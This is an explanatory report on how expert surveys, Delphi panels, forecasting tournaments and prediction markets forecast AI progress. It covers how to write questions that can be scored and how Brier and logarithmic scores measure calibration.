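# How well calibrated are expert consensus methods and forecasting tournaments on AI progress?

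## How expert panels, tournaments and prediction markets produce forecasts

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by some date, how widely people will use them and what effects they will have. Past trends cover only part of that, so governments, funders and companies also collect human judgement, mainly by four methods. In an expert survey, researchers question specialists and report their answers as given. In a Delphi study, researchers question specialists anonymously over several rounds and show the group a summary of its answers and reasons between rounds. In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask entrants for probabilities on questions that each have a fixed rule for deciding the outcome, then score the entrants by comparing their probabilities with what happened. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and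 observers read the price as a probability.

### One question, four methods

Anyone who asks forecasters how high an AI system will score on FrontierMath by a given date has to specify whose measurement counts. FrontierMath is a test of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take an expert hours or days, and the research group Epoch AI runs it. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10%, on a later version of the model and a changed set of problems, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

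The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In 2025 the institute asked panellists to forecast the best score that any model would have reached by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute settles the question using Epoch AI's figures or, if those are missing, decides with at least three outside specialists. Panellists saw some background, the settling rule and the record at the time, 19%. For each date, they gave the scores that they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, and wrote down their reasons.

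To get a single figure, the researchers line up everyone's middle number and take the one halfway along. For the end of 2030 this "median expert" forecast was 75%. Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%. A hurried reader could take that for a 23% probability, but it is a share of people. An expert whose middle number was 80% might still have thought 90% quite possible. (By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 87%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported.)

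A Delphi study of the same question would begin similarly, but with fewer people. OTexts' *The Delphi method* gives the usual panel size as 5 to 20 experts, with a facilitator who collects forecasts and reasons and never reveals who gave which. Suppose, with invented figures, that the middle half of the first answers runs from 45% to 90%. The facilitator circulates that range with the arguments for the high and low answers. As LEAP's panellists did, experts might argue for a high answer because developers can check mathematical answers automatically and so train models on them cheaply, or for a low one because too little high-level mathematics exists to train on. Everyone then answers again, and some change their forecasts. After two or three rounds, the middle half might run from 62% to 80%. The facilitator reports the average or median of the last round, giving each expert equal weight.

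Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey devised this procedure in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation, for a military problem. RAND still runs Delphi studies through an online system called ExpertLens, where panellists discuss the first-round results on anonymous message boards before answering again (Khodyakov, 2023). Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) runs much larger national surveys of future technology, in a series that began in 1971. AI is a fairly common subject of Delphi studies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI futures from the decade to 2024.

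Tournament entrants usually volunteer, and they can change their forecasts as news arrives. The best-known tournament team is the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The word "superforecaster" comes from that project; Murphy and colleagues apply it mainly to people who finished a year of the contest in the top 2% for accuracy. A successor company now runs Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Its question *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns another test, Humanity's Last Exam, and specifies the web page and time that will determine the answer. Entrants divide 100% probability among seven score ranges. In an early snapshot, the crowd had put a 34% probability on a score between 50% and 55%, 45% on 55% to 65%, and 21% on 65% to 75%.

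Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, lets entrants spread their probability over every possible score. The site combines these curves into a community forecast with a median and a middle range. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 22 forecasters produced an estimate of 42.4%. Once a question resolves, the site awards points according to how much probability a forecaster had placed near the outcome. Some contests also award prize money. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, and an AI system took first place. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters outperformed the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from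 chance.

Traders in a prediction market place bets rather than state probabilities. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) explains that Polymarket and Kalshi, the two large exchanges, match people betting "yes" on an event with people betting "no". One contract would have paid out if any model had scored 90% or more on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Struct's *AI model scores 90 on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025* lists 365 traders and $191,000 in volume for that contract.

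*Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) gives the example of a prediction market contract that pays $1 if an event happens. If it last traded at 22 cents, observers take the probability to be 0.22. A trader who thinks the real chance is 10% can buy the "no" side for about 78 cents. By that estimate, "no" has a 90% chance of paying $1, so the expected gain is 12 cents before fees. Such purchases push the price of "yes" down until nobody with money to spare sees a gain worth taking. Each price covers only one yes-or-no question. To recover the range that a LEAP panellist supplies in a minute, an exchange would have to list separate contracts at 50%, 60%, 70% and so on, and find traders for each.

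### Who answers, what they see and what they stand to gain

The methods differ in who takes part, whether participants see one another's answers, and whether anyone scores or pays them based on the outcome. The table shows the usual arrangement for each method.

| Method | Who answers | Sight of others' answers | Reward for accuracy | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Domain experts, by invitation | Usually none | Usually none | Median answer and panel spread |
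| Delphi study | Domain experts, by invitation | Anonymous summary between rounds | Usually none | Average or median of the last round |
| Forecasting tournament | Volunteers, or a team with a good record | Often the current crowd forecast | Points, sometimes prizes | Combined probability or range |
| Prediction market | Anyone willing to trade | The current price | Profit or loss | Price |

Who takes part can matter as much as the procedure, and a method's name is a poor guide to who its participants are. The website AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025 that drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less, so most respondents were not senior experts. Prediction markets are even less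 selective. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) points out that the people betting on epidemics are self-selected and typically know little epidemiology.

Seeing other people's answers can improve a forecast or make it worse. A panellist may learn of a result they had missed. They may also drift towards the group's view merely because others hold it, and then mistakes that would have cancelled out across independent answers no longer do. Delphi keeps answers anonymous, which removes one cause of this drift, deference to senior or outspoken panellists. Markets can have what Green and colleagues call a cascade, in which some traders take a price movement for new information and follow it, and others then follow them.

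Rewarding accuracy gives people a reason to report what they believe rather than what suits their employer or their reputation. Scoring also leaves a record that others can inspect later, but it requires that someone can eventually establish what happened. Green and colleagues list Delphi's ability to work without a checkable outcome as one of its advantages. Many of the most important questions about AI have vague or distant outcomes, so Delphi can cover more of them, but without any test of the answers.

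Organisers can combine these features, and LEAP already does. It is an expert survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute promises prizes for accuracy on top of a fee of about $167 per questionnaire. It also sends the same questions to 60 superforecasters and to members of the public. In one question, respondents forecast the year in which an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups filled in the same survey, so the gap comes from differences between the people, not from the forecasting method.

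An organiser can run a Delphi study with superforecasters, or a tournament that admits only machine-learning researchers, so comparing experts with superforecasters is separate from comparing Delphi studies with tournaments. If superforecasters in a scored tournament beat unpaid academics in a Delphi study, the result could reflect talent, incentives, the exchange of answers or some mixture, so it would not establish that the Delphi procedure was at fault.

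### Calibration and agreement

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes a study of roughly a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The study found that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, but that they were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Good overall calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on any one subject, including AI.

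A single outcome is very weak evidence about calibration. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey for the best FrontierMath score of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but one accurate forecast could be luck. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, which concerned an older mathematics test, the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was 69.6%. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd would see about half of outcomes fall outside its middle half, so it takes a long run of questions to show that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

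Agreement among experts is different from calibration and can be observed before any outcomes are known. If twenty experts all give a 90% chance to each of ten events and only five happen, the experts agree completely but are badly calibrated. A panel can also be well calibrated on average without agreement. For example, if half its members say 60% and the other half say 80% on every question, and 70% of the events happen, the panel's average forecast is perfectly calibrated.

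This matters most for Delphi, because the procedure tends to produce agreement whether or not the panel is right. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most of RAND's exercises a wide spread of first answers narrowed with every round. A Delphi report can call this narrowing "consensus" even if the answers still differ, since OTexts defines consensus as a spread that has shrunk to a satisfactory level. Some of the narrowing may occur because good arguments persuade panelists. But experts in one field read the same papers and can share a blind spot, which a summary of their own opinions will not correct. Green and colleagues warn that if the panel is misinformed, Delphi will "add only confidence to their ignorance".

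A narrow spread across a panel also does not mean that the individual experts feel sure. LEAP asked experts what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless taxis would provide in 2030. The median answer was 20%, and the middle half of the experts' central answers ran from 10% to 40%. The typical expert's own middle range was almost as wide, from 8% to 35%. Over all the questions that allowed the comparison, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to the uncertainty each expert expressed. If several rounds of feedback had brought everyone's central answer to exactly 20%, the panel spread would have been zero, but each expert could still have thought 8% or 35% plausible.

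## Deciding whether a question about AI can be scored

Checking calibration means comparing forecasts with outcomes, so the first step is to decide whether a question's outcome will ever be known. Often it won't be, or not for decades. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities on threats to humanity, including AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions at its first review of the results, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

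Anyone commissioning a forecast can put five tests to each question before choosing a method:

1. Will the outcome be known soon enough to be useful?
2. Can an outside source observe it?
3. Will the wording still work if the technology changes?
4. Are there enough similar questions to build a record?
5. Will the forecast leave the outcome alone?

How soon a forecast must be scored depends on the decision it informs. A score that arrives in 2050 can't help a ministry set a budget in 2028, but a funder building up forecasters' records for the 2030s could wait five years.

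Questions about money can usually be settled by a good outside source. Traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* are betting on what the AI company will be worth when it lists on the stock market, and the share price will settle the bet. Other questions have a factual answer, but nobody collects the data. *Long list of AI questions* includes one on whether at least 15% of patents granted in the US will cover designs generated mainly by AI, and leaves the answer to the best estimate of a "resolution council". This is a panel-resolved question, meaning that a panel's later judgement settles it. Organisers can score forecasts on it, but the scores will partly measure how well people guess the panel's opinion.

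The wording of a question about AI can become outdated quickly because models improve until the test it relies on barely distinguishes between them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. A question written in 2020 about which company would lead on MMLU would by then have been decided by a point or two, a much smaller difference than the question was meant to measure.

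Ten questions on ten benchmarks may not be ten independent tests of a forecaster, since one strong model released in December could settle them all the same way. The resolved XPT questions also covered bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, but someone who is good at predicting the cost of hydrogen may not be especially good at predicting AI progress.

Forecasts of AI progress can also change AI progress. The best-documented precedent is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a steady rate. The US semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its planning roadmaps, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecaster who predicted in the 1990s that the trend would continue would have scored well partly because chipmakers had planned their investment to keep up with it. *Artificial General Intelligence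 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that optimistic AI forecasts may likewise attract money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment.

A warning can also help prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid by 2029, and utilities respond by strengthening their defences. If no attack succeeds, the forecast will look too high, although it may have been right for the grid as it stood. Organisers could keep the forecast sealed until the question resolves, but then utilities couldn't use it. They could instead ask for the probability if nobody adds new defences, but that forecast can't be scored once utilities have added them. The problem is small for forecasts of a year-end benchmark score, because a few dozen people's private estimates are unlikely to change what a laboratory builds.

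### Sorting questions about advanced AI

| Type of question | Example | Where it fails | Can outcomes test a Delphi panel or a tournament? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, computing power, revenue | What will Anthropic's revenue be in 2027? | Usually nowhere, if the wording fixes who measures and how | Both |
| Arrival of AGI | When will AGI arrive? | No agreed definition or observer; it happens at most once | Neither, except on a narrower substitute |
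| Effect of a policy, if a government adopts it | How much would a licensing law delay the next leading model? | Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise | Neither on the effect, unless a trial measures it; both on what follows adoption |
| Extinction or catastrophe | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Nobody is left to score a "yes"; lesser catastrophes are too rare to build a record | Neither on extinction; both on lesser catastrophes, but very slowly |
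| Value or priority | Should a government spend more on AI safety than on pandemic defence? | No fact settles it | Neither |

No row in the table shows a Delphi panel passing where a tournament fails. If a question will have an outcome, organisers can score a panel exactly as they would a tournament, provided its members give probabilities or ranges with dates. A panel that reports only a consensus that AI "will transform medicine" can't be scored, although more specific forecasts on the same subject could be.

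The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrated the observer problem with AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind one of the tests on which the model did best, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. If a tournament had asked whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 without saying who would decide, its organisers would now have a dispute to settle.

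Governments most want to know how AI progress would change under different policies, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends building forecasts around such questions. But only one policy gets chosen, so only the forecast for that policy can be checked. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the Polymarket price on Anthropic reaching a valuation of at least $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. The remaining seven-point drop may not measure the policy's effect, because other news could have moved the price too, and traders thought it fairly likely that the courts would strike the designation down. No later outcome can settle how much the policy mattered. On Polymarket's later contract, traders gave only about a 1.5% chance to a stock-market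 valuation below $1.25 trillion, but even if Anthropic comes in far above $500 billion, nobody will learn what it would have been worth had the Pentagon done nothing.

A forecast of a policy's effect can be scored when someone measures that effect against a comparison group. If an agency gave an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of a set of schools, forecasters could predict the difference in test scores, and the results would show how accurate they were. Such a comparison is rarely possible for national rules on AI.

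Extinction questions also distort forecasters' incentives, because nobody can award points if the answer is yes. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Forecasters who care only about points should answer 0%, whatever they believe.

Forecasts of catastrophes that would leave survivors are hard to score because it takes many questions to tell small probabilities apart. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Each time no disaster happens, the first had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 99.9%, a ratio of about 1.009. It would take about 250 independent non-disasters in a row to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. No tournament has that many questions on AI catastrophes, yet the difference between 1% and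 0.1% matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to spend on prevention.

Questions of value are easier to handle when the factual parts are separated out. How likely an AI-enabled epidemic is, and how much a given programme would reduce the risk, are factual questions, though hard ones. How much a society should give up to avoid an epidemic is a value judgement, and two officials who accept the same forecast can reasonably disagree about it. A Delphi panel can map that disagreement, but it should report the two kinds of answer separately.

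### How the test setup decides an ARC-AGI-3 question

Even questions in the easiest row of the table can have ambiguous answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. In November 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% and 70.3%, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The seemingly precise question "Will any model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December 2026?" resolves "yes" on the first score and may well resolve "no" on the second. A forecaster who had said 95% would look excellent if it resolved "yes" and badly wrong if it resolved "no".

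The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Standard score lets a buyer compare companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter score shows what a product can do when used as its developer intended.

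More careful wording a few months earlier might not have helped. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI objected that the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and gave its own account in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Someone writing a question that month could sensibly have specified "the official score" and assumed there would only ever be one. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize announced that its leaderboard would carry both kinds of result from then on, which changed the meaning of "the highest score on the leaderboard".

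A question that names the harness can still be ambiguous. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it, and the best run cost about $26,000. The question therefore also has to specify the set of environments, whether any reasoning setting counts, and a cost limit if the client cares what the result costs to reproduce.

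### Letting Nick Bostrom decide

The XPT's organisers tried another way to avoid defining AGI. They asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer for 2030 was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among domain experts.

Relying on Bostrom's public statement has an advantage over a list of benchmarks, because a person can take account of developments that nobody foresaw in 2022 and anyone can observe the statement. But forecasters then have to predict what Bostrom will say as well as how the technology will develop. One superforecaster might have reached 1% by giving AGI a 1% chance of arriving and assuming that Bostrom would certainly acknowledge it. Another might have reached the same answer by giving AGI a 5% chance and Bostrom a one-in-five chance of acknowledging it in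 time, even though their estimates for AGI differ by a factor of five. Bostrom was born in 1973, so the question for 2100 also needs someone else to stand in for him.

The figures come from small groups, which Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts at around 30 superforecasters and only five domain experts. The experts' median is therefore one person's answer, and the spread among the five roughly tripled during the tournament. Hadshar also compares the forecasts with a later survey of the participants, in which the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour (or an equally profound transformation). Superforecasters who answered both the survey and the tournament question gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. They may have expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard, or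 they may have been inconsistent, which is how Hadshar describes the forecasters' views.

The question's resolution will be weaker evidence about which group forecast better than the gap between 1% and 9% suggests. If Bostrom has not affirmed AGI by the deadline, the superforecasters will score slightly better, but they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%, so it will hardly separate the two groups. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but it would be a single event, and the experts' 9% largely reflects one person's forecast.

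### Rewriting "When will AI reach human level?"

As it stands, this question has no definition, no source and no deadline. The work starts with finding out what the client means. Suppose they have in mind something like the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That covers several things that can arrive at different times, among them learning unfamiliar tasks, doing professional work, operating a computer unaided and changing the economy. A question writer in December 2026 could give each its own question:

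1. Will ARC Prize's leaderboard show any model at 95% or more on the semi-private environments of ARC-AGI-3, with the Standard harness and any reasoning setting, at noon UTC on 31 December 2027?
2. What will be the highest partial-credit score on the leaderboard of Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at the same time, counting only models scored on all 122 tasks?
3. In which quarter will a model first score 90% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to the benchmark's maintainers? Forecasters spread 100% over the quarters to the end of 2028, plus "later or never".
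4. In any calendar year from 2027 to 2031, will world GDP, adjusted for inflation, exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year, according to World Bank figures available at the end of 2032?
5. On 31 December 2029, will at least six of nine specialists, named in advance along with their replacements, agree that AI systems exist which can do most paid work as well as people, at no greater cost and without supervision?

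One rule would cover the first three: if the maintainers change or close a test before the date, the last score under the December 2026 version counts.

The thresholds are based on current scores. If the best model already had 89% on a test, everyone would be nearly certain about a 90% threshold, so their answers would reveal little about who forecasts well. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 leave room for improvement. The current score on Agents' Last Exam is less clear. Business Standard gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 59.3%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the newer model 5.2 points higher, but the two figures may not use the same measure. The condition about 122 tasks was added because of a comparison in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), in which OpenAI's model had a score on all 122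 tasks but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had one on only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

The GDP question adapts an XPT question with a deadline of 2100, to which superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.75%. It is the least direct of the five questions because AI could match people at most work for years before output grew that fast. The panel question is closest to what the client asked but has the weakest outside source, though with nine judges the result depends less on one person's views and health than it would with Bostrom alone.

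Keeping the questions separate also avoids a difficulty with the XPT's question on "advanced AI". For that question to resolve, one system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (convincing a sceptical judge that it is human), answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The question cannot resolve until the last of these four conditions is met, and someone has to run the Atari test even if the system was built for office work.

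Testable criteria are narrower than the idea they replace and usually easier to meet, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* expects dates from forecasting platforms to be earlier than survey dates based on broader definitions. A client who took the first "yes" among the five as the arrival of human-level AI would also get an earlier date. It is also worth asking forecasters for the probability that, if the three benchmarks reach 95%, 90% and 90% by the end of 2028, the specialists will say yes a year later. A low probability would show, before any outcome is known, that the forecasters themselves consider the benchmarks a poor substitute for the original question.

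## Measuring whether forecasts are calibrated

Once questions resolve, an organiser needs a rule for comparing the forecast probabilities with the outcomes. The rule should give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe. It should also help the organiser distinguish forecasters who know little from those who know something but are overconfident.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

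The most common rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it because forecasters could get good marks under other systems by hedging. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all questions:

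Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". For a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) gives the formula for the IARPA tournament, which is the doubled one. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a running test of how well AI models forecast, uses the 0-to-1 version. A 0.30 on the doubled scale is equivalent to 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, so it is better than a 0.20 there.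 The quickest way to tell which version a study uses is to check whether a constant 50% forecast would score 0.5 or 0.25.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Metaculus bases all its scores on it. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong. Under the Brier score, the same move adds less than 0.02 to the penalty for being wrong. The choice of score therefore matters most for very small probabilities, such as those of AI catastrophes.

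Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. Resolving questions incorrectly can also distort scores a lot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 1% to 5% in one automated system for resolving questions. It shows that with a steady rate of such errors, forecasters can improve their logarithmic scores by reporting less extreme probabilities than they believe.

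Both scores reward honesty in the sense that forecasters who want the best score on average should report their real probability. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance and reports *f*. Their expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*² = (*f* − 0.7)² + 0.21

Nothing they report can change the 0.21, and the other term is zero only when *f* is 0.7. The expected logarithmic score is also best at 0.7, where it is −0.61, compared with −0.69 for reporting 50% and −0.76 for reporting 90%. Statisticians call scores with this property, where only the true probability gives the best expected score, strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it. For example, if a forecaster's score were the probability they had put on the correct answer, Metaculus calculates that someone forecasting whether a die will land on six would average 0.80 by saying 5%, but only 0.72 by saying the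 true 17%.

Contest rules can undo the effect of a proper score. If only the top few places win money, entrants gain by taking risks that might help them finish in those places. Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* identifies this problem in Metaculus tournaments. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried "to maximize my probability of winning" at the expense of accuracy on each question.

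Questions with deadlines can reward forecasters for overstating probabilities early on. For example, "Will any model score 90% by the end of 2027?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the organiser averages scores over just the days before the question resolved, forecasters can improve their scores by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and giving the days after an early resolution a score of zero.

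### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A Brier score of 0.20 doesn't show whether the forecaster was overconfident, poorly informed or facing hard questions. To find out, an analyst can group the forecasts by stated probability and split the score into three parts, following a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

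Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged across groups weighted by size. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share (the base rate), averaged the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

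*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split of the average score into miscalibration, base-rate uncertainty and discrimination. In a group of events given probability *p*, of which a share *q* happened, the average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Averaged over the groups, the first term is the miscalibration and the second is base-rate uncertainty minus discrimination.

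Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance, and three of them happen. The forecaster gives five others a 20% chance, and two of those happen. The shares that happened, 60% and 40%, are each 20 percentage points from the stated probability, so miscalibration is 0.2², or 0.04. They are each 10 points from the overall share of 50%, so discrimination is 0.1², or 0.01. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The Brier score is 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

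| Forecasts on the ten events | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for one group, 20% for the other | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 60% and 40% for the same groups | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 50% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% or 0%, always correct | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second row shows that the forecaster did know something. Toning the forecasts down to 60% and 40% would have beaten the constant 50%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general condition that forecasts improve on the base rate only if discrimination exceeds miscalibration. Brier found a similar pattern in 85 real rain forecasts. Rain fell about 7% of the time when forecasters had given it less than a 20% chance, but only half the time when they had given it 80% or more. They could tell wet periods from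 dry ones, but were far too confident when they predicted rain.

The forecasts in the third row are perfectly calibrated, but they state the base rate every time, so they never separate the events that will happen from those that won't. A client who already knows the base rate learns nothing from them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 candidates. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% instead of the stated 10%, so the second forecaster is less well calibrated but much more informative. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

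*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out the opposite failure, in which a forecaster earns a good Brier score while being overconfident. This is also common enough to check for. If a forecaster says 95% or 5%, equally often, when the true frequencies are 80% and 20%, the score is about 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But a utility that reads the 5% as the chance of a serious attack will underestimate its expected losses by a factor of four.

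The split works less well on mixed sets of questions, which most AI tournaments use. A base rate makes sense for days of rain, but less so for a set that covers chip exports, benchmark scores and company valuations, because the question writer could have phrased any of the questions the other way round. If the five 20% questions in the ten-event example are reversed, so that "Will it happen?" becomes "Will it fail to happen?", the same forecaster has given 80% to all ten, and six resolve "yes". The Brier score is still 0.28, but discrimination drops from 0.01 to zero and base-rate uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.24. Merkle and Hartman's remedy is to repeat the calculation over many possible ways of labelling the answers and average the results. A client shown a discrimination figure for a mixed tournament should ask whether the analysts did this or something similar.

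### Scoring dates and ranges

Many AI forecasts are dates or quantities, which panels such as LEAP collect as quartiles, the 25%, 50% and 75% points of each forecaster's range. If the quartiles express real uncertainty, then over many questions about half the outcomes should fall between the outer two, with a quarter on each side. If far fewer than half fall inside, the ranges are too narrow. If half fall inside but nearly all the rest come early, the forecaster expects progress to be slower than it is. (Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts turns counts like these into a formal statistical test.)

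Counting hits isn't enough by itself, since a forecaster could give absurdly wide ranges on half the questions and absurdly narrow ones on the rest and still catch 50%. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend an interval score that also charges for width. For the range between the outer quartiles, the penalty is

width of the range + 4 × distance by which the outcome missed it

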